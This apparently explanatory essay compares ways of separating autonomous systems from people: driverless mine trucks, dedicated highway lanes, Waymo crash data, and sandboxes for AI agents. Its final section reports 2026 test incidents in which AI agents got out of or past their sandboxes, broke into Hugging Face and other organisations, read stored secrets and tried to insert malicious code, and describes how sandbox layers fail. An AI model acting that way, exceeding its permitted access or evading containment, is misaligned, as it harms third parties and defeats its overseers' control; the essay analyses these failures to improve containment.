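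A workers' union at BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile reported two more accidents in August 2025, saying that an autonomous truck had hit a mechanical shovel on 25 August and that another had overturned the week before. BHP replied that one had happened in March and that nobody had been exposed to danger in the collision with the shovel. Neither side reported injuries, according to Reuters' *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025).

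The union often criticises BHP and has gone on strike during contract talks, so it has reasons to publicise accidents, while BHP has reasons to play them down. Their most important disagreement for safety is over who is still in the pit. BHP says it has "totally eliminated" people's exposure while material is being moved there. The union's leader, Patricio Tapia, says workers still maintain roads and do other jobs in the area. If they do so while the trucks are running, BHP's claim is too strong.

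### The workload in the control room

Removing the drivers also leaves fewer people to notice that something is wrong. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote a controller who described looking after 25 trucks with the help of one builder, where a crewed mine would have had 40 drivers thinking for themselves. Other research they cite found that controllers worked up to six hours without a break, sometimes because nobody could replace them.

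Requests to enter the area add to the workload and interrupt the builders, whose work on the map needs sustained concentration. A mistake on the map can send a truck across a driver's path. Much of the remaining work is done outside the control room. Pascoe (2023) found that people still had to build the virtual mine, clear objects that the trucks had detected and call trucks in to be loaded. Where the software already records the data, automating reports would free some of the controllers' time at little risk.

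### Whether automated mines are safer

The most detailed evidence comes from one mine in Western Australia. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, examined 998 incidents there. Over five financial years, trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks averaged 866, about 11% fewer. The main hazard also changed, from drivers' lack of awareness to the condition of the roads.

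Burgess-Limerick and colleagues draw a much more favourable figure from the same study, a fall of more than 90% in the mine's overall incident rate over four years. Both figures can be right, but neither isolates the effect of automation. The larger one covers driven and driverless trucks together over time, so it may reflect better roads, better training or changes in what people reported. The smaller one compares the two kinds of truck, but it averages over years when the driverless system was new and may have been improving.

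Incident rates probably understate the benefit to people, because a driverless truck that rolls over has no driver to injure. Injuries per hour worked in the pit would be a better measure, but Pascoe and colleagues don't report it. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), Pascoe's doctoral thesis at Curtin University, compared the causes of incidents with mineworkers' experience of the system. It was the first evaluation of its kind, but it also covers only one site.

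Mining companies and manufacturers report better results. Rio Tinto has reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its autonomous sites as at sites with drivers. Caterpillar reports no lost-time injuries in 90 million miles of driverless haulage, according to *When Robots Collide* (2025), from the trade blog OpenAutonomy. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that the trucks are safe, so their figures should not settle the question. The Caterpillar figure is also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one lost-time injury every 30 million miles.

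None of the haul-truck incidents that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe involved a death, and Caterpillar's figure implies none in its fleet. This does not prove that driverless haul trucks have never killed anyone, because the official summaries stop in May 2021 and cover only one Australian state, and China has the most driverless trucks.

The question is hard to settle from news reports. In July 2026, for example, a large truck reversed over a light vehicle at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, killing one of the two workers inside and leaving the other with life-threatening injuries. Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026) does not state whether the truck had a driver.

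Driverless trucks probably make mines safer overall, mainly because they take drivers out of the pit. There is much weaker evidence that they make the pit safer for the people who still have to work there.

### Why mines suit this kind of separation

Driverless haulage has grown quickly. About 1,070 autonomous haul trucks were running worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and a forecast at the time was for more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. Evans cites more than 3,800 for 2025, although the two counts may not cover China in the same way. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* that one Chinese supplier, CiDi, had more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines in July 2026.

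A single mine can have dozens of autonomous trucks. The Roy Hill mine in Western Australia finished converting all 78 of its trucks to autonomous operation in late 2025, and BHP's South Flank mine has 41 autonomous trucks. Rio Tinto has automated more than 90% of its trucks in the Pilbara.

Mines suit this strategy because one company owns or leases the land, lays out the roads, buys the trucks and decides who may enter. It can close a road overnight or refuse entry to any vehicle without a positioning device. The trucks also repeat a few routes, so engineers can survey and test each one.

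The people inside are adults at work, so the company can train them and dismiss those who ignore the rules. Training them takes a lot of effort. BHP says it trained more than 4,800 workers in its automation process at Escondida, and the part of the mine it had converted by July 2025 used 33 driverless trucks and eight drills.

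## Dedicated lanes for autonomous vehicles

Unlike a mine's owner, a highway authority has to admit almost anyone with a licence and a roadworthy car, so plans to separate autonomous vehicles on public roads usually reserve one lane for them and leave the rest unchanged. The boundary may be a painted line, a row of flexible posts or a concrete barrier, and vehicles cross it wherever they join or leave the lane.

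### What a reserved lane makes easier

A motorway is already largely segregated. It keeps pedestrians and cyclists out, sends all the traffic on each side in one direction, and has bridges instead of level crossings. Reserving a lane for autonomous vehicles also removes most human drivers from it, so the software has fewer late decisions and sudden lane changes to predict.

Roadside equipment can also help. A radar on a pole can detect a stopped car beyond a bend and warn approaching vehicles by radio. A truck travelling at 90 km/h that responds in half a second and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 117 m to stop, and its own sensors may not detect an obstacle that far round a curve.

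The biggest promised gain is capacity. If two vehicles brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap only as long as the distance it travels before its brakes act. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes a second to respond travels 28 m in that time. A vehicle that receives the leader's braking signal by radio and responds in a tenth of a second travels less than 3 m. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) simulated vehicles linked in this way and found that a reserved lane carried up to 3,400 vehicles an hour when 90% of all traffic was connected and automated. That is one vehicle every 1.06 seconds, compared with one every 1.8 seconds in an ordinary lane carrying 2,000 an hour.

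### What it leaves unsolved

Close following makes merging harder. Suppose traffic moves at 20 km/h in the ordinary lanes and 100 km/h in the reserved lane. A car that moves across and accelerates at 2 m/s² takes 11 seconds to match the faster traffic, and the vehicle behind would gain about 123 m on it in that time if it didn't slow down. At 3,400 vehicles an hour, vehicles in the reserved lane are about 29 m apart, so several of them have to slow down to let the car in.

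A breakdown is also worse in a single lane with a solid barrier, because nobody can get round it. At 2,000 vehicles an hour, a 20-minute blockage holds up about 670 vehicles. People in the stranded vehicle may get out and stand on the road, and someone has to drive in to help them. Flexible posts let traffic leave the lane, but they also let other drivers in, by mistake or to skip a queue. Debris such as a shed tyre tread can land in any lane.

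Vehicles in the lane must therefore still recognise people, obstacles and badly driven cars, which removes much of the appeal of a dedicated lane.

A dedicated lane also covers only part of the trip. At the exit, either a person takes over or the vehicle drives itself through ordinary traffic, and a vehicle that can drive itself there has much less need of the lane. Dedicated lanes suit freight better than private cars because a company can put a depot beside the exit and have a driver take the load from there.

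### The American automated highway of the 1990s

The United States tried to develop a whole highway system on this principle. A 1991 transport law called for a prototype and a test track by 1997. According to the Transportation Research Board's expert review, *National Automated Highway System Research Program*, work began in 1992, and in 1994 the Department of Transportation created a consortium of nine organisations from universities and the vehicle, highway, electronics and communications industries. The consortium had three years to publicly demonstrate "hands-off, feet-off" driving, which was meant to make highways safer and allow them to carry more traffic.

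The first automated highway system in the United States was demonstrated in August 1997 on the carpool lanes of Interstate 15, north of San Diego. Workers had set magnets into the road surface a metre apart so that cars could steer by sensing them, according to Wastewater Digest's *Nation's first automated highway system demonstrated in San Diego* (2000). The 7.6-mile (12 km) stretch needed about 12,000 magnets for each lane. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported that people read the newspaper or did paperwork while the cars drove, and that none of the cars crashed or broke down.

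The road was closed to other midday traffic, so the demonstration showed that the technology worked on a prepared road in good conditions, but not what would happen if a stray driver entered the lane or a car failed in the middle of a closely spaced group. Some of the vehicles followed the road by camera instead of magnets, and part of the programme mixed automated and manual driving, which is closer to the approach driverless-car companies later took.

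The department stopped funding the consortium soon afterwards and turned to driver aids for ordinary traffic. In *An Overview of Automated Highway Systems (AHS)*, Cheon partly blames the consortium, which had two conflicting roles and whose members struggled to agree. Their disagreement is unsurprising, since carmakers gain from putting the intelligence in the car and highway contractors from putting it in the road.

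Cost was another objection. Smithsonian Magazine's *The National Automated Highway System That Almost Was* reproduces a critique from the time by a writer named Lowe, who expected the government to spend more than $40 billion over 20 years on smart vehicles and highways in general. Lowe was astonished that nobody had organised against the idea, despite evidence that it might worsen the traffic problems it was supposed to solve.

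Automated highways are also hard to introduce because drivers have no reason to buy cars that steer by magnets until many roads have them, and states have no reason to install the magnets until many drivers own such cars. Driver aids and driverless taxis avoid this problem because each vehicle is useful on existing roads.

### Trucks at night in Japan

Japan has come closest to a working dedicated lane. *Dedicated self-driving truck lane to open in Japan* (Jen, 2024) reports that the economy ministry published plans in March 2023 to dedicate a lane of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, in central Japan, to self-driving trucks overnight. The lane is about 100 km long and gives autonomous trucks priority, but other vehicles can still use it. Using it at night is a form of separation in time, and it inconveniences other drivers little because the road has room to spare.

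The software company Tier IV made its first test runs of autonomous trucks on highway priority lanes in May 2025, according to Awan (2025), *Tier IV successfully tests autonomous trucks on highway priority lanes*. The runs were part of a government project that aimed to operate driverless trucks between relay points such as service areas and logistics depots, according to Just Auto's *Japanese truck makers launch L4 autonomous trials*. The plan included joining the expressway, changing lanes and parking at the other end, so the trucks could not rely on the priority lane alone.

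In February 2026 a Tier IV semi-trailer made two round trips between Tokyo and Osaka, about 500 km each way. The system drove about 100 km of each leg, on the Shin-Tomei. Vietnam Investment Review's *TIER IV tests autonomous semi-trailer with Yamato and Mitsubishi Fuso* gives the level of automation as "2+", at which a driver must keep watching the road. Level 4 allows driverless operation within set conditions. The engineers measured the trailer's sway, its lane keeping and how long the driver's hands were off the wheel, but four trips are too few to estimate a crash rate.

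A month later another Japanese company, T2, drove a truck about 500 km between the Tokyo and Osaka regions without the driver taking the wheel, according to a company statement in Washinmura's *T2 Achieves Japan's First Automated Toll Gate Passage by Autonomous Truck* (2026). The priority lane covers only about a fifth of that distance, so most of the trip must have been in ordinary traffic. T2 has since begun testing automated passage through toll gates, where a priority lane on the main road would not help.

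Japan's transport ministry has a more radical plan for the same route, a separate freight corridor between Tokyo and Osaka. Automated carts would carry goods along the median or verge of the highway or through tunnels. With no drivers, passengers or ordinary vehicles, the corridor would be more like a railway than a traffic lane, and building it would cost far more than reserving a lane.

### Michigan and China

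The road company Cavnue is developing a lane on Interstate 94 between Ann Arbor and Detroit. The full project would cover almost 40 miles, according to Michigan Public's *MDOT seeks feedback about pilot program for self-driving cars* (2024). A three-mile pilot started in spring 2024, and the state's transport department expected it to end in December 2025. Cavnue paid for the design, permits and construction (Michigan Public, 2024).

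Flexible posts separate the pilot lane from its neighbour, and poles in the median carry cameras, radar and radio equipment. Companies test vehicles there outside peak hours, but the lane is open to all drivers except those in semi-trucks, so it does little to separate automated vehicles from other traffic. The equipment communicates with cars that have Level 2 aids, such as adaptive cruise control, whose drivers still have to pay attention.

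The complete version might separate automated vehicles from other traffic more fully. The Michigan Department of Transportation's *CAV Corridor Project* says it would convert an existing general lane, probably with a physical divider. Access points at least 2,000 feet (610 m) long would give drivers room to merge. The department's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor* explains that the lane would first admit all cars and might later admit only connected and automated ones. Federal officials approved the project's next stage in 2025, but their approval does not show that the lane improves safety.

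China has reserved more road. The expressway from Beijing to Xiong'an, a new city to the south, has 108 km of lanes designated for autonomous driving, with sensors and communication equipment alongside, according to the government site gov.cn. China Daily describes eight lanes, with the two inside lanes for self-driving cars, one of the four in each direction. Tests began in May 2024, and Zhang Hongjun, chief engineer of the company that runs the Hebei section, called them an attempt to explore new ways of operating expressways. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Smart Expressway Opens in China* reported that a self-driving truck practised merging and overtaking at another Chinese test section, where dedicated lanes were still only a hope.

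### The capacity problem

Suppose a road has three lanes that can each carry 2,000 vehicles an hour, and demand is 5,400 vehicles an hour. Traffic flows because the road can carry 6,000. If the authority reserves one lane for autonomous vehicles, the other two can carry only 4,000 vehicles an hour. To avoid congestion, at least 1,400 of the 5,400 vehicles, or about 26%, must then be autonomous.

If only 10% of vehicles are autonomous, the reserved lane carries 540 vehicles an hour, about a quarter of its capacity. The other two lanes can carry only 4,000 of the remaining 4,860 vehicles an hour, so the queue grows by 860 vehicles an hour. At 7.5 m per vehicle across two lanes, the queue is more than 3 km long after the first hour.

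For a road with *n* lanes of capacity *c* and total demand *D*, the minimum autonomous share is:

*p* = 1 − (*n* − 1)*c*/*D*

A negative result means that the authority can reserve the lane without causing congestion. On the three-lane road, this is true whenever demand is below 4,000 vehicles an hour, so Japan's choice of night hours makes sense. The table keeps demand at 1,800 vehicles an hour for each existing lane and varies the width of the road.

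| Lanes in one direction | Demand per hour | Places left for others | Autonomous share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,600 | 2,000 | 44% |
| 3 | 5,400 | 4,000 | 26% |
| 4 | 7,200 | 6,000 | 17% |

Driving autonomous vehicles closer together does not lower these thresholds, because the shortage of space is in the ordinary lanes. It helps only once there are many autonomous vehicles. If closer spacing let the reserved lane carry 3,400 vehicles an hour, the three-lane road could carry 7,400 instead of 6,000, but only if about 46% of the vehicles were autonomous.

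Simulations give broadly similar thresholds. *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?* (2021) cites studies that put the minimum at a 20% share and four lanes. According to *Freeway network design with exclusive lanes for automated vehicles* (2019), Talebpour and colleagues simulated a Chicago freeway and found potential benefits above a 50% share with two lanes and above 30% with four. These figures are somewhat higher than those in the table, probably because real traffic arrives in bursts and vehicles lose time changing lanes.

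Talebpour and colleagues got the best results when autonomous vehicles could choose whether to use the dedicated lane. Another study in the same review found that optional use helped only when these vehicles were common.

On city roads, the case for a reserved lane depends even more on how busy the road is. *Impact and Implementation of Reserved Lanes for Automated Driving* (2020) simulated main streets with traffic lights and recommended a first reserved lane in light to moderate traffic once automated vehicles reached a 10% share. On congested streets, where a city would most want extra capacity, it recommended none until the share passed 60%.

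The benefit depends heavily on how closely modellers let vehicles follow one another. *Freeway Lane Management Approach in Mixed Traffic Environment with Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reaches 12,000 vehicles an hour in one lane in its most aggressive scenario. At 100 km/h, that leaves each vehicle 8.3 m of road, including its own length. If a tyre blew out at that spacing, the next car would have almost no time to react, so planners should not count on such figures.

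There is less evidence on safety, and not all of it is favourable. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, also described in *Freeway network design*, exclusive lanes raised throughput by up to 84%, but safety in the mixed traffic worsened when few vehicles were autonomous. Lane changing is a likely reason. Planners usually choose the lane farthest from the ramps, so on a three-lane road an autonomous vehicle has to cross two lanes of human drivers to reach it and cross them again to leave. If 540 vehicles an hour each enter and leave the lane once, they add 2,160 lane changes an hour, counting each move into a neighbouring lane.

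### Driving among everyone else

Instead of using dedicated lanes, most driverless-car companies map an area in detail, test their cars there, and let them drive only within that area and under conditions they have tested. This boundary confines the cars without keeping people out.

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has by far the most evidence. The table compares Waymo's own figures with those in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

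| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | about 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Crashes counted | any reported injury | serious enough to report to the police |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

Crash rates for autonomous vehicles and human drivers are hard to compare, mainly because companies have had to report even a scrape to the federal government, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo therefore focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, and raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police. It also weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

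Teoh and colleagues instead read the reports on 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that 22% met this test, counting doubtful cases, and 64 of those involved Waymo's driverless cars. The judgement is subjective, but Waymo's rate would equal the human one only if the count were about 203, which would mean they had wrongly excluded about 139 of the other 308 driverless Waymo reports.

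The advantage varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human one, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may partly explain San Francisco's smaller gap. The advocates also object, as the headline indicates, that average human driving is a poor standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating a benchmark that includes drunk and distracted drivers does not make a car "safe".

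Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which lowers the number of injuries. Empty cars do not explain the lower overall crash rate, and Waymo finds a similar fall in airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether the car is occupied.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo does not yet publish a separate rate for deaths. It includes them in its count of serious injuries, which is 95% below the human benchmark.

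These results apply to one company. Other operators do not publish comparable mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all US operators, using a language model to classify the written reports. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless-car crashes as of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was in front about eight times as often as it was behind. The rear-end finding uses the structured part of the reports. The finding on turns is less reliable because the model classified crash types correctly only about 74% of the time.

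Rear-end collisions are Waymo's most common kind of injury crash, with 88 cases, and its 48% improvement over human drivers in these crashes is one of its smallest. If most of them happen because human drivers run into the car in front, a dedicated lane would help by keeping those drivers out. But both studies cover city streets, where nobody proposes to keep human drivers out, and exclude freeways, where most dedicated lanes are meant to go.

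### Driverless trucks on ordinary highways

Autonomous trucks will provide the missing highway evidence, but they have not driven far enough yet. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora, an American developer, had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026. Even if those miles included no serious-injury crashes, the true rate could be as high as one per 147,000 miles or so, at 95% confidence. That is far above Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on city streets, which is about one per 4.8 million miles.

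The companies are expanding without waiting for dedicated lanes. Aurora launched a second generation of driverless trucks in July 2026, and its manufacturing partner Roush aims to be building them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). Volvo and its partners have started a service in Texas (FleetOwner, *Autonomous notes*, 2026).

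California issued its first permits to test heavy autonomous trucks in August 2026, to Aurora and a competitor, Kodiak. Days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). If the union's main concern is jobs, a reserved lane would not settle the dispute, because the trucks would still have no drivers.

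### Who pays and who gives up road space

A reserved lane takes space from people who have already paid for the road. In the three-lane example with 10% autonomous vehicles, the other 90% of drivers sit in a growing queue beside a mostly empty lane. New technology usually reaches wealthier buyers and large companies first, so the delay would fall mainly on people with older cars. Supporters can answer that the lane has to be reserved early because it gives people a reason to buy autonomous vehicles. Today's drivers would then face delays for a benefit that may take decades to arrive.

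Michigan has avoided the conflict so far by admitting all cars and having Cavnue, rather than taxpayers, pay for the pilot. The company will eventually want a return, perhaps from tolls. Admitting all cars also leaves autonomous vehicles mixed with human drivers, and the state would have to restrict access to the lane to separate them.

Buses would make better use of the space in the meantime. Fifty buses an hour with 42 passengers each carry 2,100 people, as many as 1,400 cars with an average of 1.5 people each. A bus lane can be worthwhile without autonomous vehicles, and Michigan lists better public transport among the project's aims.

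The case for reserving road space for driverless taxis is weaker because they often drive empty. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so each passenger-carrying mile requires almost two miles of driving. If the same were true in all its cities, Waymo's injury-crash rate per passenger-carrying mile would still be about 64% below the human rate per mile, but its taxis would not save road space. A taxi ride that replaces a walk or a bus trip adds traffic and some risk, however well the car drives.

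A reserved lane on a motorway has little effect on pedestrians, because the law already bars them from it, but one on a city street could make crossing much harder. Someone walking at 1.2 m/s takes about 3 seconds to cross a single lane, and a lane with a vehicle every 1.8 seconds leaves almost no gap that long. People could cross only at traffic lights, and the city would have a reason to put up railings between the crossings, which would force long detours like those caused by the fences along Brightline's tracks.

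Operators might want railings to save time, even where their cars are safe, because anyone can step off the kerb and hold up a car that reliably stops for people. The safety case for railings is weak. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from its benchmark for human drivers, on streets where people were free to cross.

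## Isolated computing environments for AI agents

Whoever runs an AI agent can control its surroundings more fully than a highway authority can control a road. A developer can decide in advance which files the agent may open, which programs it may start and which computers it may contact, and block everything else. A sandbox enforces these limits, which makes it the closest digital counterpart to the fence around a robot cell.

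The AI model usually runs outside the sandbox. It produces text that includes commands, and another program runs them and returns the output. *Sandboxing*, a guide to testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that these commands very often have to run in a dedicated, isolated environment. A sandbox therefore needs at least one crossing to let commands in and output out.

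### Four layers of isolation

AISI classifies isolation along three axes: how much a sandbox limits the agent's tools, how well it protects the host (the computer that runs the sandbox), and how much it restricts contact with other systems over the network. A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another.

The lightest layer is a restricted process, which is a running program that the operating system limits to a short list of permitted files and actions. This uses almost no extra computing power, but the process shares the operating system with everything else on the computer, so a single flaw in the operating system can expose the whole machine.

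A virtual machine imitates a complete computer, with its own operating system, inside a real one. A program that takes over the virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the real computer. A hypervisor is usually much smaller than an operating system, so it has less code that could contain a flaw. Running a program in a virtual machine uses more memory and takes longer to start than running it directly on the real computer.

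Neither layer protects the outside world if the sandbox has an internet connection, because a program can then contact distant computers without breaking through either one. The third layer is a network that blocks all outside connections except those on an approved list.

The last layer is a computer with no outside connection. This is expensive for a large AI model, which has to run inside the boundary too and may need a cluster of specialised machines. People also carry things in and out. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, reached isolated computers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, probably on a USB drive.

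| Layer | What it blocks | What still passes | How it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Files and actions that are not on its list | Requests to the shared operating system | A flaw in the operating system, or too generous a list |
| Virtual machine | The host's files, memory and other programs | Requests to the hypervisor, and files copied in or out | A flaw in the hypervisor |
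| Blocked network | Contact with outside computers | Connections on the approved list | A flaw in an approved service, or a wrong setting |
| No connection | All remote traffic | Whatever people carry in or out | An infected drive, or a cable that someone plugs in |

### What has to get through

An agent that writes software needs packages, the ready-made code that most programs depend on. The developer can copy packages into the sandbox beforehand and disconnect the sandbox from the internet, but then the agent can't get any package that nobody foresaw it would need. If 2% of 5,000 test runs need a missing package, 100 runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Many developers instead keep a connection to an internal server that fetches packages from the internet on request. This connection is needed to keep the work going, like the opening through which parts enter a robot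 cell.

Test data is easier to control because operators can load it once, before the run starts. But the sandbox does not check what the data means, so a document may still contain a prompt injection, which is text written to make the agent follow someone else's instructions.

An agent's results have to leave the sandbox to be useful. A test score carries little risk, but a finished program carries much more because somebody will probably run it outside the sandbox, where none of the four layers applies.

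### Confinement, zones and conduits

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to prevent a program from passing information to anyone except its caller. His example was a customer who gives confidential data to a service on a shared computer. Campbell notes in *The Confinement Problem*, a summary of the paper, that total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program, would work but is impractical. If the program may call others, each of them must be either trustworthy or confined too. Even a legitimate output, such as the bill for the service, can carry hidden information. Lampson thought it unlikely that anyone could rigorously identify every such channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

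IEC 62443, a series of international standards for protecting industrial plants from cyberattack, is designed for plants that need network connections. Engineers divide the plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and send all traffic between zones through controlled connections called conduits. A chemical plant might put its office computers in one zone, the controllers that open valves in another, and the system that shuts the plant down in a third. The standards define four security levels, from protection against accidental misuse to protection against skilled attackers with ample resources.

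In these terms, a sandbox is a zone and the package server is part of a conduit. Plant engineers mostly worry about attackers getting in from a less trusted zone. With an AI agent, the skilled attacker may be the program the developer put inside the sandbox. A conduit built to withstand only accidental misuse is therefore too weak for a capable agent, even if no outsider can reach it.

### Three failures in the summer of 2026

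Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, two AI companies and a government institute disclosed that agents had acted against real organisations during tests. All three were measuring how well the agents could attack computer systems and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability.

OpenAI's test environment allowed one outside connection, for installing software packages, and its models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software that handled that connection (OpenAI, 2026). The models then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

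OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had breached Hugging Face. The main activity began on 8 July, and Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible after an internal alert on 19 July. It had earlier chances to catch the problem, when a team saw agents with forbidden internet access in late May and when staff looked into suspicious activity on 27 June but decided that the test could continue.

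Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes environments that the company believed were closed but that were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The review found three incidents, across six runs, in which models got into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious one, they obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July.

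In August, while preparing records for an outside investigator, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did, and found no other case as severe.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so there was no network boundary to fail. AISI's *Incident Report* confirms that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer refused to approve. AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July, and security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

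| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network boundary | One permitted connection | Believed closed, in fact open | Open by choice |
| Consequence | Break-in at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own systems | Access to the systems of three organisations, then a fourth incident | 19 unauthorised actions, no known harm |
| Time to discovery | 11 days from the start of the main activity | At least 12 weeks for the earliest of the first three, about seven months for the fourth | Three days |
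| What led to discovery | An internal alert, after the victim had gone public | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Routine security monitoring |

AISI's figure of 10 in 122 runs is about 8%, but the unauthorised actions were very unevenly spread across models. Nine of the ten cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. The remaining five models had 44 runs between them and took no unauthorised actions. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused material it had left online, so the ten cases were not independent. Some tasks also had a faulty prompt that made them look unsolvable within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

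### A missing boundary and a defeated one

News coverage often described all of this as AI "escaping", although OpenAI's models had to defeat a barrier and Anthropic's went through an open connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

A missing boundary is fairly easy to fix. Before each run, a short program inside the sandbox can try to reach the internet, and the run starts only if the attempt fails. This is like testing a gate switch at the start of a shift. Such a check would very probably have caught Anthropic's error.

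The same check would not have helped OpenAI, which had tested and validated its sandbox, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The setting was as intended, and nobody knew about the flaw. Lampson's rule applies here. The sandbox confined the agents, but they could call a package service that had its own internet access, so they were only as confined as that service.

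Repetition makes such flaws more dangerous. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting through a barrier on each attempt. Over 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A second barrier of the same strength, with unrelated flaws, lowers the chance per attempt to 1 in 10,000 and the chance over 300 attempts to about 3%. But developers run these tests many thousands of times, and over 30,000 attempts the chance is again about 95%. Extra barriers therefore delay a breach, which is useful only if someone is watching for the first barrier to fail.

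A fence that can stop a robot arm today can stop it next year, because the arm does not look for gaps. A more capable AI model, however, may find a way out of a sandbox that held the previous one. Developers therefore have to test the sandbox again for every new model, even if they have changed nothing else.

Neither Anthropic's nor AISI's agents tried to break out of their sandboxes, but this is weak evidence of safety because an agent with an open connection has much less reason to break anything. Anthropic later built simulations that included tasks an agent could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 was the most willing to leave the sandbox. In a simulated copy of the flawed exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that simulations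 may not predict what models do in the real world, but 30% is far too high for the boundary to be optional.

### Were these just configuration errors?

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. The company has since changed its view and now thinks the models were biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and pursued their task recklessly. It still believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The two explanations are compatible, since the agents' behaviour caused the damage after an open connection let them out.

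A configuration error still counts as a failure of the barrier, because physical barriers fail through error too. The robot cell in the 1984 death had a gap beside its gate, and the mine's water cart was hit at a junction that was on the map but not on the ground. The important measures of a boundary are how often it fails and how soon somebody notices.

The frequency of such incidents is hard to estimate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, roughly 1,900 times lower than AISI's rate. But these incidents could not have happened in a properly sealed sandbox, so the sealed runs are little evidence of what happens when the connection is open. The six runs also don't measure how often somebody leaves a connection open, since many agents with access might have done nothing wrong.

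Configuration errors are probably common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a check of recent tests in the company's own sandboxes found various mistakes that models had made use of, though none led to a break-in outside them. Anthropic's four known incidents all occurred in tests built by the same partner. A wrong setting in a template opens every sandbox copied from it, whereas a gap in a factory fence endangers the people around one cell.

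Slow discovery is the more serious weakness. A laboratory that leaves a connection open once a year gives its agents one hour of unintended access if it notices within an hour, but about 2,000 hours if it takes 12 weeks. By that measure, AISI's response was much better than the companies', but its general monitoring detected the activity only after it had happened.

Victims may not notice an intrusion either, whereas a hole in a fence is visible. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions. Lampson warned in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* that a leak generally leaves no sign.

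### What each organisation changed

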